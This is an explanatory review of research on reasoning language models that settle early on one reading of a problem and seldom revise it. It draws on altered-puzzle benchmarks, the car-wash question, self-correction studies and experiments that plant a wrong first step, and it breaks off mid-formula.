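# How reasoning models fix on a first reading of a problem and fail to revise it

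## What it means for a model to fix on a first reading

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands. OpenAI introduced one of the first such models, o1, in September 2024, and Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek now offer their own.

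Companies that make reasoning models present the trace as the place where a model catches its own mistakes. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Thinking* describes Claude models restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping paths that fail. Some researchers doubt that models correct themselves as often as this implies. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the self-correction of reasoning models overstated. Some suspect that a model settles on one reading of the question in its first lines, and that everything afterwards, including the checking, depends on that reading.

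### How a trace comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far, including the user's question and whatever the model has already written, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model writes its reasoning in the same way. DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 model with a template that puts the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and the model generates both by this process. The blog post *What is reasoning* makes the same point with OpenAI's gpt-oss model, where special markers separate the reasoning from the reply but both are the same kind of text.

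A model working like this cannot delete a sentence it has written. It can recover from a mistaken line of reasoning only by adding text that retracts or ignores it, and the mistaken line stays in the input. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, notes that such reconsideration often opens with "wait" or "alternatively".

A statement early in a trace also makes later statements that agree with it more likely, because language models learn from documents whose authors mostly stay consistent with what they have already written. If the second line says that six people are sitting at a table, most of the likely continuations will be about six people. This is only a tendency. The model samples each token with some randomness, so two runs on the same question can diverge early. Researchers use this randomness in resampling, where they restart a model many times from one point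 in a trace to estimate how it will end.

### Reading, strategy and answer

The question "Anna is treating six friends to dinner at a place that charges £20 a head. What will the bill be?" can be read in two ways. If Anna only pays, six people eat and the bill is £120. If she eats too, seven people eat and the bill is £140. Most people would probably expect Anna to eat.

A model's reading, or interpretation, of a question is the version it solves in its trace, which in this example has either six diners or seven. Its strategy is the method it applies to that version, such as multiplying the number of diners by the price or adding up the bill person by person. Its answer is the final figure.

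A model can change its strategy or its answer while keeping its first reading of the problem. Suppose the trace begins "six diners at £20 each", and the model multiplies, doubts the result, then adds £20 six times and gets £120 again. The model has changed its strategy and checked its arithmetic, but this check could not have revealed that it had left Anna out of the count. Or suppose the model writes by mistake that six times twenty is 140. This answer happens to match the seven-diner reading, so a researcher who scored only answers would mark it correct. If the model then corrected the arithmetic to £120, its score would fall even though it had fixed a real error.

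Commitment is the point after which a reading, a strategy or an answer no longer changes. Every trace has to end somewhere, so commitment is a problem only when it is premature, meaning that it comes before the model has gathered or used evidence that should have changed its course. In Anna's case, that evidence might be a later sentence saying that the restaurant has only one table, for seven. Self-correction means that a model finds and repairs an error in its own text without being told about it. Most studies measure answers, or sometimes strategies, because an answer is easy to compare with a key, while scoring a reading requires someone to work out from the trace which version of the problem the model was solving.

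### Two findings from 2023

Before reasoning models existed, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied what models do after giving a wrong answer. The researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that they expected no such model to settle in a single step, such as whether a number is prime or whether a chain of flights joins two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and justified the answer afterwards. When the answer was wrong, the justification included false claims that supported it. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745 (which is 9685), but rejected 13 as a factor when asked about it separately. Across the three sets, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims in a fresh session, and ChatGPT 67%, so the models mostly had the relevant knowledge. Zhang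 and colleagues called the effect snowballing and attributed it to training that rewards continuations consistent with the text so far. The overall scores (GPT-4 averaged 16.6%) make the models look worse than they are, because every question in a set had the same right answer, and a consistent bias towards the other answer would pull a score far below half. Telling the models to think step by step first cut the error rates to 30% or less, though GPT-4 still snowballed in about 95% of the cases it got wrong.

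In the other experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again without outside feedback. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier papers had reported gains, but their programs used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on GSM8K in this experiment too. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its GSM8K answer about three times in four, and when it did change an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning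 was correct. Part of the drop may come from the instruction to review, which can push a model to change its answer. With milder wording, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K, which is one question in a sample of 200. Neither experiment examined how the models had interpreted what they were asked.

### What reinforcement learning promised

Zhang and colleagues had suggested training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, an admission of the mistake, and then the right solution. Reinforcement learning offered a way to get that behaviour without anyone writing the examples. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If rechecking its work leads to more right answers, the model should learn to do it more often. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, claimed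 that through reinforcement learning the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try another approach when the current one fails.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a much fuller account. R1-Zero, an early version of the model, earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format, but not for its reasoning. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". In one example from the paper, the model is solving an equation with one square root inside another. After squaring both sides twice and reaching a fourth-degree equation, it stops, says it has had an aha moment, and starts again by squaring both sides. The model reconsiders its working here, but not its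 reading of the problem.

We might expect that pattern because a trace that starts right and never revises earns as much reward as one that goes wrong and recovers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a Google model to make two attempts at each problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning both attempts improved, but the second gained no more than the first, because the model had learned to give its best answer first and then keep it. To get real correction, they had to keep the first attempts close to the original model's for a while, then give extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The choice of training problems may also matter. R1-Zero was trained on mathematics, code and logic problems whose results a program can check, and such problems usually have one intended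 reading. This training probably gives a model plenty of practice at correcting calculations and rather little at abandoning an interpretation.

### When revision helps

A small calculation shows what is at stake in more or less revising. It is an illustration and the numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that the model's first reading is right, s the chance that it drops a right reading, r the chance that it repairs a wrong one, and a the chance that it answers correctly once it has the right reading. The model ends on the right reading either by starting there and staying, which has probability p(1 − s), or by starting elsewhere and moving, which has probability (1 − p)r. So

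final accuracy = a[p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r].

With a = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Behaviour | s | r | Ends on the right reading | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never revises | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Revises rarely | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.702 |
| Repairs wrong readings more often | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.774 |
| Also drops right readings more often | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.630 |

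The model in the last row corrects half of its wrong readings and still does worse than one that never reconsiders. Revision helps only if (1 − p)r exceeds ps, or equivalently if r/s exceeds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.8, a model must be more than four times as likely to drop a wrong reading as a right one. At p = 0.95, it must be more than 19 times as likely, so revision has to be more selective when first readings are better. That may be part of why GPT-4, with 95.5% of its first answers right, had so little to gain in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The same arithmetic applies to strategies, where a high s corresponds to underthinking, which means leaving a promising line of thought too soon.

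The formula simplifies by allowing only one revision per problem, treating every problem as equally easy to misread, and assuming that a wrong reading never yields the right answer. The dinner bill example shows that the last assumption is false.

Kumar and colleagues measured the counterparts of p, s and r for answers instead of readings, using an instruction to prompt the second attempt. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their model got 52.6% right at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second before the special training. Their figures imply that it spoiled about 30% of its right answers (s) and repaired about 10% of its wrong ones (r). After training, it went from 60.0% at the first attempt to 64.4% at the second, with s down to about 0.02 and r up to about 0.145. Nearly all of the benefit came from the fall in s, so the model had mainly learned to leave right answers alone.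 With the first attempt held at 60%, the fall in s alone raises the second from about 46% to 62%, and the rise in r adds roughly two points.

### Which traces researchers can study

Measuring any of this inside a trace requires seeing the trace, and the large laboratories show little of theirs. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it would not show users the raw chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text for signs of misbehaviour. Its current developer guide still offers only summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries. At Anthropic, a second model writes the summary, no setting returns the original, and on many models even the summary is off by default. A summary can keep the main argument but leave out a one-line doubt about what the user meant.

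So most studies of traces use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These include R1 and gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers the raw text that the company's hosted models withhold. Open weights also let researchers start a model partway through its own output, which they must do to plant an error in a trace or resample from the middle of one. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested mainly open models because most closed ones do not allow this.

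The models in these studies are also often small. Liao and colleagues ran their central experiments on versions of R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with seven and eight billion parameters, and the effect may be stronger or weaker in the largest systems. Outside researchers studying closed models can see only the models' answers and actions, plus whatever the companies choose to publish from the reasoning traces.

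## Familiar problems with one condition changed

Altered puzzles often let researchers infer from a model's answer alone how it read the problem. Researchers change one condition of a well-known problem so that the answer changes too, then check whether the model gives the old one. In a famous puzzle, a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full, and the manager fits in a new guest by moving everyone one room along. In one altered version, a garage with infinitely many spaces is only partly full, and the question is how the attendant can make space for a new car. The attendant can point to an empty space. A model that moves every car along has probably solved the original puzzle instead of the altered one.

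### Building the altered problems

The garage question comes from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), which introduced 164 altered problems, some from competition mathematics (the AIME and MATH500 sets) and the rest from popular puzzles. For the mathematics problems, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini propose five variants of each original, each with an unusual condition that led to a different solution and answer. Then o3-mini, a reasoning model, solved the variants and checked that they were consistent and solvable. One original problem asks for the chance that a runner wins exactly five of six races, where each result depends on the one before. In its variant, there is only one race and we are told that the runner won it, so the chance is 1.

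These checks missed some mistakes. Two of the six mathematics samples printed in the paper have wrong answers. One accepts x = −1 for an equation whose denominator is zero at that value, and the other gives 1/36 as a minimum when 1/84 is possible. A third sample asks for the minimum of a quantity that has none. The researchers graded the mathematics by exact match with the answer key, so a model that handled these problems correctly would have been marked wrong. The puzzles are better evidence, although a language model graded those.

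### Noticing the change and losing it

To separate misread problems from failed solutions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the first 15 paragraphs of each response and asked whether any steps resembled the reference solution. They then calculated accuracy among the responses that passed this check. They tested pairs of models, one member of each pair using long reasoning and the other not, and ran each problem 16 times. These are the puzzle results for five of the pairs, in per cent:

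| Model | Long reasoning | Passed the early check | Correct | Correct among those that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 84.2 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 96.3 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 89.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 79.7 | 52.8 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 94.1 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 94.1 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
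| DeepSeek V3 | no | 80.0 | 54.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 97.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 73.0 | 30.2 | 40.9 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 97.7 | 38.4 | 39.1 |

The researchers concluded that reasoning models are more rigid than ordinary ones. The Qwen3 and Claude rows support this, but reasoning made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and QwQ-32B got more puzzles right than the model it was built on. The last column also probably favours the models that do not reason at length, because the check covers only the first fifteen paragraphs. That may be the whole of a short answer, so passing means the model was on the right track throughout, while in a long trace passing means only that it started on the right track.

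The most interesting result on first readings is Qwen3-32B's. With reasoning on, about six in ten of its responses contained something from the right solution near the start but still ended in a wrong answer. It behaves more like a model that drops right readings too easily than one that simply sticks to its first reading. But the check for parts of the right solution was lenient. The reference solution to one coin puzzle begins by restating that all the coins are identical, so a trace might pass by copying out the question. Passing shows that the model registered the new condition, not that it could solve the problem with it.

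Evidence from cutting the reasoning short supports the same conclusion. When the researchers forced Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens, it got 51% of the altered AIME problems right. At 6,000 tokens it got 40%, at 10,000 tokens 36%, and with no such limit 30%. The margins of error are wide, at six to eight points either way. The easiness of the altered problems cannot explain why longer reasoning made the answers worse. On the original AIME problems, the 2,000-token limit cut accuracy from 73% to 29%. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, scored higher on the altered problems from both sets at medium and high reasoning effort than at low.

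The researchers sorted the faulty traces into three types. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps reinterpreting the question. In "input distrust", it decides that the question contains a typo or translation mistake. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones. Only partial instruction attention looks much like settling on one reading early. Interpretation overload is closer to the opposite, and in input distrust the model has read the new condition and then rejected it.

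### One altered puzzle, step by step

Another set of altered puzzles shows that a model can read the new condition correctly and still apply the old method. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand so that the answers became obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

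The chameleons cannot all become one colour. Let P be the number of purple chameleons, Y the number of yellow ones, and S = P + 2Y. When purple meets yellow, the island loses one of each and S falls by 3. When purple meets maroon, it loses one purple and gains two yellow, so S rises by 3. When yellow meets maroon, it loses one yellow and gains two purple, so S stays the same. The remainder when S is divided by 3 therefore never changes. S starts at 43, which leaves remainder 1. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, S would be 45, 90 or 0, all of which leave remainder 0.

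The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now every purple one can meet a yellow one, all 30 turn maroon, and the puzzle is over. Malek and colleagues printed part of the solution that OpenAI's o1 gave. (This is its visible answer, not its trace.)

1. o1 announces an "invariant" argument, meaning one built on a quantity that never changes. This is the method for the original puzzle, where the task is to prove something impossible.
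2. It defines S as above and finds that the remainder is 0. That is correct for 15, 15 and 17, so o1 has read the new numbers.
3. It reasons that the only possible single colour is maroon. This is also correct, because 47 purple chameleons would leave remainder 2 and 47 yellow ones remainder 1.
4. It concludes that all the chameleons can turn maroon.

The conclusion is true but does not follow from the invariant. The invariant can rule out an ending, but it cannot prove that the chameleons can reach one. An island with three purple chameleons and no others also has remainder 0, but it can never turn maroon because no two chameleons of different colours can meet. Malek and colleagues marked o1's answer as correct and its solution as wrong. o1 read the problem correctly but took its strategy from the puzzle it knew.

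Human annotators found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of those repeated nearly all of the original solution and gave a wrong answer. Even so, the reasoning models did better than most of the others. o1 and R1 each solved about 60% of the altered puzzles, o3 solved 74%, and GPT-4o solved 20%. All of them solved at least 75% of the originals. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that long reasoning makes models more rigid, but the two studies built and marked their puzzles differently, and Malek and colleagues did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

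### Memory or misreading

Malek and colleagues also tested whether the models were remembering the original puzzles. For 64 of the altered puzzles they produced a reworded version with the same logic, so that the chameleons, for example, became fans of Arsenal, Chelsea and Spurs who change team when they meet. A model that fails on the altered puzzle but solves the reworded one knows how to do the reasoning, so the familiar text probably led it astray. Percentages correct for four of the nine models:

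| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better after the rewording, so the familiar wording caused some of their errors. It accounts for most of GPT-4o's loss and about a third of o1's, while o3's five-point gain is only about three puzzles. The rest of o1's loss may still involve memory, because a puzzle about converting football fans is recognisable as the chameleon puzzle, or it may come from a general tendency to treat problems like this as hard.

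*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for the role of memory. The study removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so nothing needs explaining. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred human participants did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had invented a trick.

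The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This pattern is hard to explain unless the models were relying on memory. But the researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so the experiment shows only how models first respond to a riddle, not whether reasoning further would have corrected them.

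Not every test finds simple recall. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), researchers removed clues from published logic puzzles until several solutions were valid, then asked three open models to give one. A model that remembered the published solution should have favoured it. Each model chose it at a rate within about 0.6 percentage points of the rate predicted from fixed solving procedures, with a margin of five or six points either way. The models were fairly small, and nobody knows whether they had seen the puzzles in training.

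A more charitable explanation is that the model suspects a mistake in the question. A person who types out a famous riddle with one word changed may well have misremembered it, and a model trained on the internet has good reason to suspect this. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* tested this by telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no typing errors and that it must follow the conditions as written. Across three wordings of this note, accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, and on altered MATH500 problems from 31% to between 32% and 41%. On the unaltered AIME problems it stayed near 73%. Suspicion of a typing error therefore explains some of the failures, though perhaps fewer than these gains suggest, since the note also told the model to follow instructions. Fascendini and colleagues considered a similar defence, that treating anything shaped like a riddle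 as a riddle is a sensible bet, but replied that the model still has not checked whether the content calls for a trick.

### Deriving an answer and advocating one

Memorisation is mostly not a problem when a question isn't adapted from a famous one. For example, someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began as a Mastodon post whose author found that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, put the question to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025. The model could not have memorised a solution to a question that appeared the following year, though it could have learned that people walk short distances.

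Jo ran the question 210 times, with thinking on and off and under five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question). Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 runs, driving in 10, and neither in 6. In every combination of prompt and mode, at least 85% of the sampled runs ended in "walk", even when Jo stated in the prompt that the car was parked in the user's driveway. Thinking helped slightly, as nine of the ten correct answers came with it on. It had seemed to help more in Jo's first attempt, which limited responses to 1,024 tokens, but many traces were cut off before reaching an answer. The apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

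Jo distinguishes between deriving an answer from the premises and advocating one, which means fixing the answer first and then producing arguments for it. Each of those arguments may be sensible. In one trace that Jo describes, the model treats the question as a matter of preference and weighs walking speed, weather and effort. It comes close once to the decisive point, which is where the car is, with "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...", but moves on without settling it and recommends walking. Its arguments for walking are all reasonable if the question is how a person should travel 100 metres, and it never revises that reading.

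Jo's figures do not show how often the model settled on its answer before reasoning. Jo tried to score that separately but left it out because the scoring method failed validation, with 82.8% accuracy. The 194 runs are therefore a count of wrong answers, and a model that reasoned honestly from a mistaken reading would produce the same count.

Jo also looked for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, using an activation oracle, a second model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Just before Qwen3-8B wrote its recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six runs that ended in "drive", which suggests that walking was the default and that Qwen3-8B sometimes overrode it late.

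Jo calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A reading taken just before the recommendation comes after the thinking, so it cannot show that the model decided before it reasoned. At the start of the response, the oracle read "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that recommendation, and the increase from there to the point just before the recommendation was not statistically significant. The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. When the text already included the recommendation, the oracle got 2 of 16 right on an open question and 11 right when Jo named the two options. Jo tested only one layer of one small model. Resampling measures more directly when an answer becomes fixed.

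Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a better picture of the first inclination in *The Model Says Walk*. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" without any reasoning, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that had understood that the car must come along would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. But the preference for walking faded with distance in the same way for both trips, and making the destination a car wash only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. In six of the seven models, this shift was too small to produce "drive" until the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. These models had treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the distance, so it is hard to say that they had adopted one reading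 and rejected the other.

### Retests on newer models

The failure is shrinking, though unevenly. Early in 2026, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 models ten times each whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that five models always answered "drive", including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose "drive". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar Pro misread the question even when it correctly chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food causes emissions.

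A model can also say "drive" out of caution. Li and colleagues tested for this with 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden condition, such as changing a couch into a lamp, which a person can carry. They scored each model by how often it chose the demanding option when the condition applied, minus how often it did so when the condition did not apply. A model that always answered "drive" would score zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option every time the condition applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not. The rates were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the raters' overall score, which was probably inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The models' remaining misses were concentrated in problems of the car-wash type, where an object has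 to be at the destination.

Success on the bare question may not carry over to real use either. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in all 100 runs when the prompt made it lay out its answer in fixed parts. With the same instructions inside a longer prompt from a commercial product, it was right in only 0% to 30% of runs. Jo had found that a similar format made Qwen3-8B recommend walking every time, so the effect of such instructions varies by model.

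The newest of these models still fail on harder questions. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed on them. The more informative result is that models often pointed out the flaw and did the task anyway, Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5% of the requests, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and GLM-5.1 on 44%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the same facts without the surrounding task, the models usually answered correctly, much as GPT-4 could reject its own false factors in a fresh session. A model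 that points out the flaw and continues has not misread the request, and may be doing what the user asked.

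## The first reasoning step and the final answer

Altered puzzles show how a trace ended but seldom where it went wrong. Liao and colleagues looked for the error within the trace and concluded that it often occurs at the very beginning. In their example, Aya walks 9 km each morning and stops at a café for the same length of time each day. At her usual speed, the outing takes 4 hours, including the stop. When she walks 3 km/h faster, it takes 2.5 hours. How long would it take if she walked 1 km/h faster than usual?

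If the model starts by treating the café stop as fixed, it finds that Aya usually walks at 3 km/h and spends an hour in the café, which leads to the right answer of 195 minutes. Leaving the café out at the start gives a usual speed of 2.25 km/h. The model could still catch this mistake later, because the faster outing would then take about 1 hour 43 minutes instead of 2.5 hours. Liao and colleagues wanted to know how often models recover from a wrong first step like this one.

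### Forcing an answer early

The main experiment used two open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made the second by distillation, training a small Qwen model on text generated by its own larger models. Each model attempted 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, 64 times per problem.

Liao and colleagues treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. The distilled model used that word about 14 times per problem and Qwen3-8B about 20 times. To find out what answer the first step supported, they cut the trace there, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and let the model write its reply. They classed the first step as correct if the reply was right, and compared that result with the answer at the end of the full trace. They excluded problems that a model always or never solved, leaving 38 for the distilled model and 37 for Qwen3-8B.

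The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with the problems grouped by how many of the 64 full traces were right.

| Traces that were right | Distilled 7B, correct first step | Distilled 7B, wrong first step | Qwen3-8B, correct first step | Qwen3-8B, wrong first step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 33% | 56.7 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| 33% to 67% | 80.2 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Over 67% | 97.2 | 63.9 | 89.8 | 84.9 |
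| All | 79.7 | 39.7 | 68.5 | 56.7 |

The main result is the distilled model's 40-point gap. Hard problems could produce a gap like this even if the first step had no influence, because they make both a wrong first step and a wrong final answer more likely. Difficulty explains little of the distilled model's gap, since 33 to 43 points remain within each difficulty group. For Qwen3-8B it explains more than half, since the gap falls from 12 points overall to about 5 within each group. Some of those 5 points may also come from difficulty, because the groups are wide. A better test would compare traces with correct and wrong first steps on the same problem, which should be possible with 64 traces per problem.

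Liao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.60 between getting the first answer right and getting the final one right. Problem difficulty probably explains part of this correlation too. When outcomes are simply right or wrong, a gap between 79.7% and 39.7% cannot produce a correlation above about 0.41. They calculated the 0.60 "over all questions", which may mean that they added back the problems that were always or never solved. Those problems would raise the correlation because their first and final answers mostly agree.

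### What counts as a wrong first step

In this experiment, a first step counts as wrong if the model could not yet give the right answer from it, even if the step contains no mistake. The paper's example of an incorrect first step comes from a problem about a two-by-two grid of unit squares. Each of the grid's 12 sides is red or blue, every square must have two sides of each colour, and the task is to count the possible colourings. The model begins by correctly counting the 12 segments, notes that the squares share all but the outermost sides, and considers treating the segments as points in a network. The accompanying notes list as mistakes the assumption that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true, and the "unnecessary abstraction" of treating segments as points.

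The abstraction solves the problem quickly, but the opening stopped before reaching the answer. The four inner segments form a ring, with one square between each neighbouring pair. If a square's two inner segments match, there is one way to colour its outer sides, and if they differ, there are two. Of the 16 ways to colour the ring, 2 have no changes of colour, 12 have two changes and 2 have four, so the total is 2 × 1 + 12 × 4 + 2 × 16 = 82, which is the right answer.

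The correct first steps have the reverse problem. Openings that ended at "Alternatively" could be long (in a related test they averaged 1,355 tokens, or about a thousand words), often long enough to solve a contest problem. If the model already has the right answer by then, the rest of the trace is mostly checking, and the experiment measures whether the model keeps that answer. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) concluded in *FoE* that the first solution in a trace tends to be the best one. Their method, which improves the first solution and discards the later ones, raised accuracy by up to 19.0% and cut the number of tokens by 37.7% to 70.4%. So a correct first step may predict a correct answer largely because it already contains one.

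The evidence that the beginning matters more than the middle is weaker. In one analysis, Liao and colleagues measured how closely each reasoning step resembled the model's final written solution. The first step was the most similar in all five models they tested, even after they removed text that merely restated the question. But this similarity doesn't show that the first step caused the answer, because a passage that works through the whole problem will naturally look more like a written solution than one that rechecks a single subtraction.

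### A finished solution with one wrong number

To test cause more directly, Liao and colleagues changed the first step themselves. They took a correct final solution, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version they changed the final number by 1 or 10. One solution, for example, finds that a length is 100/13 and has to add the numerator and denominator. The correct version gives 100 + 13 = 113 and the altered one gives 103. These are the models' final accuracies in per cent:

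| Model | Right number in the first step | Wrong number in the first step | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4 | 64.4 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0 | 46.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0 | 74.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 | 78.7 | 21.3 |

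The change to the text is tiny, so the wrong number must cause the difference between the columns. The distilled 7B model corrected it only 28.5% of the time, although the correction only required adding 100 and 13. The largest models recovered in most cases and never abandoned the right number. Size does not fully explain recovery, since the 1.5B model recovered more than twice as often as the 7B model.

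Qwen3-8B behaves differently from the others. It dropped a right answer in 28.6% of cases and repaired a wrong one in 37.0%, so its r/s, the ratio used in the earlier calculation, is only about 1.3. At those rates, revision would help only if fewer than about 56% of its first answers were right. The distilled 7B model repairs fewer wrong answers but has an r/s of about 5.5, because it hardly ever drops a right one. Both models could be called poor at self-correction, but the distilled model revises too little, while Qwen3-8B revises almost indiscriminately.

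This experiment is a good test of whether a model notices a slip in what looks like its own work, which is roughly what other planted-error tests measure, but a poor test of whether it can give up a first reading. The altered text contains a correct reading of the problem and a sound method, with one sum wrong, so the model never has to reconsider what the question means. The researchers also did not plant the same error later in the text, so the experiment cannot show that errors at the start are especially harmful.

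### LaBoR and its smaller losses

Liao and colleagues released the paper in June 2025 with a benchmark called LaBoR, short for "Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning", which used unfinished openings that had gone wrong on their own. The distilled 7B model wrote up to eight openings for each of about 100 contest problems, and 667 of them reached the word "Alternatively". The researchers removed those from which the model could already give the right answer, leaving 495. They then had the 7B model and a 14B relative continue each one and removed any from which either model recovered, leaving 301. They kept one opening per problem, which gave 53 test items.

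They put each opening at the start of another model's trace and compared that model's accuracy with its accuracy on the question alone. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points. Each of the 53 problems is worth 1.9 points, so these losses amount to two to six problems. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had the highest score at 47.2%, lost nothing.

These losses are much smaller than the 66 points that the distilled 7B model lost in the altered-step test, mainly because the comparisons are different. In the altered-step test, the baseline was a text that already contained the right answer. In LaBoR the baseline is the model's own attempt, which may well begin badly too, because the filtering favours hard problems. Suppose a share w of a model's own openings are wrong, and its final accuracy is A after a right opening and B after a wrong one. Its accuracy on the bare question is (1 − w)A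 + wB. Planting a wrong opening brings that down to B, so the loss is

(1 − w)(A − B).

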